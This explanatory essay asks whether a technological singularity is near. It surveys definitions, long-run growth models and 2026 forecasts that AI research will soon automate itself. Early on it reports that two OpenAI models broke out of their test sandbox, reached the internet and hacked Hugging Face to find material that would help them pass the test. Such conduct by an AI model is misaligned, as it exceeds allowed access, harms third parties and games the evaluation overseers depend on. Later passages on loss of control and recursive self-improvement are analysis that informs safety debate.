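# Is the technological singularity near? How rising AI capability and censorship could hasten or delay it

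## What a technological singularity is and what "near" means

A technological singularity is a point at which technical progress, driven by machines that improve machines, becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Mathematicians were discussing a similar idea in the 1950s, and futurists and science-fiction writers wrote about it for decades afterwards. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies began using the word to describe the present. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), interpreted this to mean that AI had reached the stage of improving itself.

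The timing helped the remark spread. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of their sealed environment during an internal security test, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

Within the week, two University of Sydney researchers, Riemer and Peter (2026), replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that Altman was wrong. They wrote that the term has a precise meaning, which requires that a machine repeatedly improve itself and that its intelligence exceed ours. They argue that current models meet neither condition. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, do not change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make it smarter, people have to start another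 training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. Riemer and Peter also doubt that comparing AI with human intelligence means anything, since AI far outdoes people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people and machines can't be compared on a common scale, no machine could meet the second condition, and the singularity would be impossible by definition.

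The larger problem is that Altman was dating the start of a process, while Riemer and Peter were asking whether a finished state had arrived, so both could be right. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the view in his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", as a gradual transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Altman's own usage also shifts. In July he spoke as if the singularity had already begun, but by 6 December he was saying that we are "on the eve of the singularity", as *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. He is therefore describing a mood as much as a date. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) points out that there is no agreed threshold for judging his claims.

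### Five definitions

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster pace of technology and of changes in how people live. He wrote that this pace seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. He did not make clear which of them chose the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to that usage. Ulam's sentence is about accelerating progress in general and does not mention thinking machines.

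In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

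Good's argument gives a reason to expect better machines to follow the first one, but no reason to expect each to follow faster than the last. If the improvements came more and more slowly, they would hardly amount to an explosion.

The best-known definition comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, adopts Good's idea of runaway intelligence growth and adds a claim about knowledge: the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to encounter it, as an opaque wall across the future. They had once set their unknowable worlds millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now placed those worlds in the near future. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity,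 and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

Vinge is also the authority Riemer and Peter cite for their precise meaning, and his text is looser than their paraphrase. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using the computer counts as superhuman;
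- biological improvement of the human brain.

The last two don't require a machine that rewrites itself, and Vinge suspected that amplifying human minds would be much easier than building artificial ones. He did expect any greater intelligence, however it came about, to create a still greater one in less time. The Sydney researchers therefore describe the runaway correctly but allow for fewer possible causes than Vinge did.

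In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come around 2045, mainly through people merging with the machines they had made and multiplying their effective intelligence a billionfold. Good expected machines to leave people behind, but Kurzweil thought only unmodified humans would be unable to follow what was happening.

Economists define a singularity in terms of growth, without reference to minds. Ordinary growth is exponential. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years, and no year stands out. In a singularity, the growth rate climbs without limit. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Those periods add up to 40 years, and within them the economy doubles infinitely many times. More generally, let output Y grow according to dY/dt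 = aY^(1+b), where a and b are positive constants. Starting from Y₀, output reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(a·b·Y₀^b). Setting b to zero gives exponential growth, in which output never becomes infinite. (In a milder variant, the growth rate rises for ever but output stays finite on every date.) No real economy can become infinite, so the equation has to fail before that date. The useful question is how long growth could keep speeding up before then.

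An economy's size alone does not meet this definition. The payments company Stripe told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January 2026, though it conceded that the term is "fuzzy" (TechSpot, 2026). According to Gizmodo, the company has been imagining a "quadrillion-dollar world" and listing the bottlenecks to reaching it. Such an economy would be several times the size of the present one, but steady growth of 3 per cent a year would also produce one over most of a century.

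### Recursive self-improvement in four steps

Most current arguments for a near singularity rest on Good's mechanism, now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

1. A company trains a model that can do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments or suggesting what to try next.
2. The company puts many copies of the model to that work, and they find better training methods sooner than its human staff would have done alone.
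3. The company uses those methods to train a successor, which is better at research than the model it replaces.
4. The successor takes over the research, including parts the older model could not manage, and the cycle starts again.

The improvement in this cycle happens between one model and the next, so no model has to alter its own weights while it runs, and the Sydney reply's point about frozen weights doesn't apply. Riemer and Peter's other observation is stronger. They grant that models already help by generating training data and writing code, but note that people start every round. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly reports that in August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, and that no company had reached full recursive self-improvement, in which the cycle runs with minimal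 human guidance.

Several companies were trying to use AI to improve AI. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, was leaving with colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which planned to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose.

Even if the cycle starts, it may progress slowly. Each round could yield a bigger gain than the last, or each new discovery could take more work once the easy ones run out. AI researchers call the moment the cycle gets going "takeoff", and they have long argued over whether it would be fast or slow. Fortune (2025) placed Altman among those who expect a slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff.

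### Which event a forecast dates

A forecast for "the singularity" usually turns out to be a forecast for something more specific. The candidates differ a good deal.

| Event | What is true once it has happened | Where it would show first |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | AI does all the programming on an AI project, and human programmers add nothing worth their time | Inside a few companies |
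| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Inside a few companies |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | In tests, then in professional work of every kind |
| Visible change in the economy | Output, wages or employment depart plainly from their earlier trend | In national statistics |
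| Loss of human control | People can no longer correct AI systems or shut them down | Possibly nowhere, until someone tries |

Each of the first three requires more than the one before. A programmer can work to a specification, but a researcher also has to decide which experiments should get scarce computing power and what a puzzling result means. TED-AI extends the requirement beyond AI research to law, medicine and all other intellectual work.

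The other two have no fixed rung. Economic change could come long after TED-AI, since companies must redesign how they work and governments must build expertise. Axios warns that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories might take much longer to reach daily life. Economic change could also start early, with systems well short of TED-AI. The usual statistics might not show it. According to Sanders, Altman told his interviewers in December that AI is so deflationary that GDP may go down while people's lives get much better. If he is right, the economists' singularity might never show up in the statistics, even after Vinge's had happened.

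Loss of control is even harder to place. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an AI would have to escape its test environment, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still switch them off. A system might meet Jackson's criteria without being a top expert in anything, and a TED-AI might always remain obedient.

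Two forecasters can agree about every fact and still give very different dates for the singularity. For example, both might expect automated coding in 2027, SAR in 2029, TED-AI in 2032, a visible break in economic growth in 2040 and a merger of people with machines in 2060 (these dates are made up). The first thinks the singularity begins when AI starts to speed up AI research, and says it is already here. The second follows Kurzweil in defining it as the merger of people with machines, and says 2060. They would make the same bets on every event in the table, but their answers to a survey would be more than thirty years apart.

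Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave recursive self-improvement a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028, according to the May instalment of metatrends' *Tracking the Singularity*. In October he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun in 2026. He probably uses "singularity" for the start of the process and "recursive self-improvement" for a later stage, though he may have changed his mind between the two statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls being partway there "the foothills of the singularity". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

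The meaning of "near" varies just as much. Vinge meant within thirty years, and said he would be surprised by a date before 2005 or after 2030. *The Singularity Is Near*, by Kurzweil, put the singularity forty years away. Altman's "eve" suggests a much shorter wait, though he gave no date. A claim that the singularity is near can therefore be checked only if it specifies an event and a number of years.

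### Four claims about what moves the date

Whichever event counts as the singularity, people disagree about what would hasten or delay it. Some claim that rising AI capability hastens it through the four-step cycle described earlier, helped by the money and talent that each advance attracts.

A second claim is that rising capability delays the singularity, because more powerful systems frighten people into restraint. Altman, who calls himself a natural-born tech accelerationist, now wants AI companies to accept common limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and Stanciuc reports that Altman reached this conclusion with regret. Anthropic decided in April 2026 against releasing its Mythos model for fear that people would use it to get round security protections across the internet. By June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers, so the delay was short, and a company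 can still use a model for research while withholding it from the public. Vinge thought restraint was hopeless because each advance in automation brings such a large advantage that a government which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

The remaining two claims concern censorship, in which an authority suppresses what people publish, read or say. It differs from secrecy, in which those who made a finding, or a state acting for them, withhold it. The argument that censorship delays a singularity is that researchers need to read and criticise one another's work, so an authority that slows the spread of ideas should also slow the research that depends on them. Vinge offers some indirect support for this, since he listed the ever faster spread of ideas among the symptoms of an approaching singularity and saw promise in the anarchy of the early internet.

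The opposite claim is that censorship hastens the singularity. An authority that can silence people who fear for their jobs or safety removes an obstacle that might have slowed a technology. Repression can also drive researchers to places where they get more done. Ulam recalls that von Neumann, who had by then settled in Princeton, found scientific work in pre-war Europe almost impossible because of the political tension. Von Neumann went on to do some of his most important work in the United States. In his case, political pressure in general, rather than censorship specifically, slowed science in one place and sped it up in another.

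The claims in each pair describe opposing effects, but both can be true, so the question is which effect is larger. The answer may differ between events. For example, a limit on training more capable models would delay TED-AI but do little to stop businesses from reorganising around the models they already have.

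## The case from long-run growth curves

Some forecasts of a singularity rest on very long records rather than on what AI companies are doing now. Computing has been getting cheaper for more than a century. The world economy has tended to grow faster as it has grown larger, and seems to have done so for much longer. Both trends continued through wars, depressions and complete changes of technology. Forecasters who rely on them argue that such durable trends will probably last a few more decades, and that if they do, they will lead to a singularity around the middle of this century. This argument doesn't depend on knowing which invention will come next.

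### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology speeds up its own development because people use each generation of tools to build the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design better ones. If knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to the computing power available, that power grows exponentially. Kurzweil added that people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and the extra spending produces knowledge faster, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

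Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how much speed $1,000 would buy after inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the fifth. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually reaches its limits, but he expects another to take over, as had already happened four times.

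He derived two dates from this trend. In 1999 he predicted that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, which means conversing in writing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He expects an AI at that level to be far ahead of the best humans in most fields, so his 2029 event is close to TED-AI. He put the singularity at 2045. He repeats both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) and writes that "we have kept on schedule".

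The research group AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation behind the later date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He thought that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines would match the computing capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, when he placed the singularity, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines would have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts sees no clear reason to place the singularity so late, since machines equal to all human brains combined ought to be disruptive enough.

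A bigger problem is that the arithmetic assumes much faster growth than Kurzweil later reported. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and he allowed about fifteen years for them, or one every six months. In his 2024 book he gives the actual doubling time as about sixteen months. At that pace thirty doublings take forty years, which moves the date from 2045 to the 2070s.

Sixteen months is also longer than the one year he reported in 2001, although his law implies that the doubling time should keep shrinking. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data was:

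calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies that computing power per dollar should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil reports a rise of about 11,200-fold. That is still enormous, but it fits ordinary exponential growth well and doesn't show the acceleration that his law adds to Moore's law.

### S-curves and the choice of what to plot

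Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks even ordinary exponential growth is an illusion. His *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The usual equation is X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth that remains. Early on, almost all the growth remains, so the curve looks like an exponential. The exponential is 15 per cent above the S-curve only when growth has covered about 13 per cent of the distance to the ceiling.

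A trend that still looks exponential may therefore have only a sevenfold increase left. Kurzweil expects an exponential to start transforming society at its "knee." Using cases such as American oil production, Modis estimated that a trend could increase at most about fourteenfold from that point, which would rule out a singularity.

The sevenfold figure is a minimum, because a curve that hasn't bent yet could be at any small fraction of its ceiling. The maximum comes from Modis's assumption that nothing below roughly a tenth of its ceiling can have a serious impact on society. Growth in computing has since refuted that assumption. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, which defends Kurzweil's curve, cites more cautious analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. Even a three-year doubling time makes computing 64 times cheaper in eighteen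 years. Modis also expected internet use outside America and Europe to level off for a time at about 33 per cent, but roughly three-quarters of the world is now online.

His better reply to the claim that a new technology always takes over is that a series of S-curves can be part of a larger S-curve. His *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) adds that slow periods separate one curve from the next. Kurzweil's doubling time has lengthened from twelve months to sixteen, which could be the start of a slow period or of the larger curve flattening. Nobody can tell which from the price data alone.

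Another objection, that Kurzweil chose what to plot, has limited force for computing because his chart follows a consistent rule. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) explains that the dots are the machines that offered the most computing for the money in their day, though these were not necessarily the machines most people were buying. Kurzweil did change units partway, and from 2000 onwards his projection counts the simpler calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. He estimated that this moved his dates by only about six years.

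The objection is much stronger against his history of everything else. Kurzweil points out that the gaps between great events keep shrinking, from billions of years for the first cells to tens of millions for the main animal body plans and a few years for the World Wide Web. But people know more about the recent past and divide it more finely. Someone writing in 1900 could have listed the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light, and concluded that great events were converging on 1900.

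The choice of events also makes the trend hard to test. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, notes that believers in a singularity relied partly on 28 milestones from a study some twenty years earlier. He calculates that if their exponential trend were right, five more milestones of the same importance should have happened by now, and he sees none. A believer could answer that large language models are one, and neither side has a rule for deciding what counts. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from 128 milestones and assumes that 14 of them are equally important.

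### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Kurzweil's curves never become infinite. He calls "singularity" a metaphor, and his date for it depends on how much computing he considers transformative. A hyperbolic curve does become infinite, at a date set by its equation.

Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows according to dx/dt = 0.01x², the growth equation from the economists' definition of a singularity with a = 0.01 and b = 1. The solution is x = 100/(100 − t). Dividing the equation by x gives the growth rate, 0.01x, which starts at 1 per cent a year and rises in proportion to x. Under exponential growth, the rate would stay at 1 per cent.

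| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

At year 50 the two curves still differ by only about a fifth, so it would be hard to tell from rough measurements which one the data followed.

### Friday 13 November 2026

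The best-known hyperbola describes world population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at various dates between the time of Christ and 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in an electrical engineering department, suggested that people are different because they can talk to one another. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, so its growth rate should rise with its size. They fitted this idea to the estimates and got:

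N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula roughly divides 179 billion by the number of years left. The formula's typical error across two thousand years was about 7 per cent. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the final date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

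The final date, 2026.87, is 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. According to UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), the formula was tongue-in-cheek. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. But von Foerster and his coauthors seriously wanted governments to halve the birth rate, and they warned that people's descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

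Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, world population was slightly ahead of the formula's curve. But the pattern had already failed by then. To stay on the curve after 1994, population had to grow by 3 per cent a year, and at a rising rate, whereas actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. The total still matched in 1994 only because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula implied. The formula gives 179 billion people one year before doomsday, but there were only a little over 8 billion when the day came.

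The curve stopped fitting the data because higher output no longer led to more people. For most of history, better farming produced more food, which let more children survive, and some of them found further improvements. During the last century or so, families in most of the world began having fewer children as they became richer, though new ideas continued to raise output.

### Roodman's model of world output

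If extra wealth no longer leads to population growth, total output may be a better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate than population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, annual output rose from $1.6 billion, when about four million people lived at subsistence level, to about $74 trillion.

Earlier curve-fitters had treated events such as the Black Death as scatter around a smooth line. Roodman built chance into the growth process itself, so that a disaster in one century lowers the starting point for the next. He used stochastic calculus, which economists also use to price financial options, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. He hoped that including randomness would make infinite output one possibility among several, but it came out as almost certain. Starting from 2019, the model's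 median year for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either side, and it gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never becomes infinite.

Roodman also showed that this behaviour follows from fairly standard economics. For example, an economy might make one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth speeds up because people invest part of their output in technology, which everyone can use at once. Textbook models don't produce this result because they assume that technology improves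 at a fixed rate, however much people spend on it.

That is probably the best argument for taking the curves seriously, since it gives a reason for their shape as well as a fit to the data. But Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the model leaves out something that will start to matter, such as the time people need to adopt inventions. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, the model's output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is unstable, and that its future could be an explosion, an implosion or some mixture of the two. His sixteen-year range also doesn't account for the possibility that he has the wrong kind of model.

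World output grew faster between 1820 and 1913 than the earlier data implied, and it has grown more slowly since 1990. Roodman estimates that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power of about 0.55. For such a curve to become infinite in 2047, output should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Roodman's own figures have it doubling between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 per cent a year. World output in 2019 was therefore in roughly the same position as population in 1994, with the total near the curve and the growth rate far below it. A critic quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* similarly points out that world output grew by about 6 per cent a year in 1965 but by only about 3.5 per cent after three doublings.

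### Hanson's growth modes

Slower growth since the 1960s is less of a problem for economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson thinks the economy has grown at a steady exponential rate for long periods, with rare jumps to a much faster rate. In his preferred version of the model, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years. The industrial economy would double every 6.3 years once the transition from farming was complete. Each jump multiplied the growth rate by more than a hundred.

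If the next step is about as large as the earlier ones, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. Most of Hanson's estimates of when this might start fall between 2067 and 2120, but two, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. Such a change would give little warning. In his illustration, the economy grows more in the six years after the new mode becomes noticeable than it did in the previous two million years.

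Hanson's steps fit the data better than a smooth hyperbola, with a typical error under 2 per cent against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But the forecast depends on only two jumps between human economies, and two cases can't show how large a third would be or whether there will be one. Hanson wrote in a later version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. When he tested the model on data up to 1900, it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020, so he trusts its growth rates more than its dates. Even the rates look doubtful now. An economy on its way to doubling every 6.3 years should be speeding up, but the latest doubling in Roodman's data took nineteen years.

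### How much the ancient data can bear

Smooth acceleration and sudden steps lead to different forecasts, and data on growth before the Industrial Revolution could help us choose between them. Ben Garfinkel looked at that data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found the early figures almost worthless. A classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer showed that population growth rose in proportion to population. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeological data, which Garfinkel thought somewhat better, did not clearly show hyperbolic growth either. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that this could have been a one-off change, in which case there is no long trend to extend.

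Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that a 50% error in the estimated population of 1 AD would change the apparent trend, and that real errors could easily be larger. But the rival theory, that history moved in distinct steps, also relies largely on guesswork about the distant past, and it needs more adjustable numbers to fit the same record. From 1500 onwards, when the figures are decent, growth plainly sped up over several centuries.

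Roodman objected in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size, as in the worked example above. A curve still reaches infinity if the growth rate rises much more slowly than that, so rejecting exact proportion doesn't rule out a singularity. Roodman did accept that growth may have come in episodes, and that all of them may be over.

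Garfinkel seems right that the ancient record can't establish a trend, let alone a date accurate to within sixteen years. The modern record is good enough to show both the acceleration after 1500 and the slowdown since the 1960s. The argument for a new acceleration therefore depends on whether something can restore the feedback that failed when richer families stopped having more children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict an explosion once machines can substitute very effectively for human workers, because people can then use output to make more workers directly. On this view, the date depends on when AI can do the work of the people who produce new ideas, which can't be determined from curves of population or past output. The economist William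 Nordhaus has proposed tests for whether such an explosion has begun.

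## The case that AI research automates itself by about 2027

In November 2026 several forecasters concluded that AI might take over AI research, a field that depends on new ideas, during 2027. They argue that AI already does much of the work, that each gain in capability brings the next one sooner, and that there is no clear obstacle to full automation.

### The argument

Most of the evidence about how much work AI already does comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code is only part of research, and more code doesn't always mean more progress. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of all its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.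 According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, one researcher used to need a day or two to code an idea and get the experiment running, but AI now does that part, so the researcher tries more ideas.

The independent evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI assistance affects AI development at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

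Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers must be working far more than twice as fast to produce this doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve about two and a half to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times because AI may not account for all of the speedup.

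Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power to test ideas. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so sustaining it for months takes even more labour. Cotra settles on a labour uplift of roughly tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

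If that uplift keeps compounding from one model to the next, it would lead within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't easily check METR's finding, and a bottleneck could still appear later, when AI has taken over everything except the hardest parts of research.

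The argument also combines two predictions, that AI will soon do all AI research and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. The most detailed forecast of November is mainly about the first.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

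In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own research. On 10 November 2026 the group published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), mainly in response to METR's estimate. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. The 2025 scenario didn't reach that level until about April 2027, so AI was about five months ahead of the scenario.

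The forecast focuses on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which must match the judgement of the best human research team and do all the programming. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when it would arrive.

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent improvement in AI's judgement about experiments | July or September 2027 |
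| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability index | The growing effect of each extra point on the speed of research | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulated futures that match the present acceleration | February 2027 |

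"Research taste" is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. The first method assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace, without accelerating further. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which adapts the group's model, reports that AI's taste in the model improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste follows a bell curve, a year at that pace would take an AI from the level of an average researcher to that of the best in about 740. At nearly double that pace, the same gain would take a little over six months.

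The answer is July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method leaves out any further speed-up from automation, so its date will be too late if each gain speeds up the next. The date could also be too early, because taste is much harder to test than coding and may not improve as steadily.

Labour uplift gives the latest date. In August, the group applied a version of this method to coding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 once AI could do all the coding. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over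 four doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May 2028. The November forecast extrapolates in a similar way from the uplift that staff report, and puts SAR in mid-2028.

This method also leaves out the feedback from automation, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that steady doubling is too conservative, but they accept that staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that the figures come from informal polls that staff answered with emoji on Slack, an office messaging service. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models.

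OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, who typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. But the researchers were comparing the newest models with GPT 5.2, an older model, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever help GPT 5.2 already gave. The true uplift is probably between 1.3 and 12. If it is well below 12 and grows at the same rate, this method puts SAR later than mid-2028.

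The automation method extends a chart from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research and development AI performs. This gives SAR in late 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, did the same exercise and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might carry out nearly all of it by the end of the year. Here too, the calculation omits any speedup from automation.

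The share of tasks automated can also be a misleading measure of how much work remains. The last tasks AI takes over are likely to be the hardest, and people tend to find new work once machines do the old. An AI could handle 95 per cent of the tasks on the chart and still depend on people for the most important decisions.

The fourth method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point has recently sped up research more than earlier points did. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a point used to make research 5 per cent faster and now makes it 10 per cent faster. Ten more points would now multiply the speed of research by 2.6, rather than 1.6 as before. The method assumes that the effect of each point will keep growing at its recent rate.

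That gives a date of December 2027 if the staff reports are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so the whole speed-up has happened since then, the date is July 2027. Changing one assumption about the past moves the date by five months, which suggests the method is fragile, because it relies on how quickly a rate has been changing over a short period.

The last of the five methods is the only one that models how automation would speed up later research. The group used a computer model to simulate many possible futures under different assumptions, and kept those in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In half of these, SAR arrives by February 2027. That is earlier than the research-taste estimate, partly because AI tends to start with better taste in these futures. In the median case, its taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026.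 The dates moved later when the group also required that the speedup had been only 1.2 times in May.

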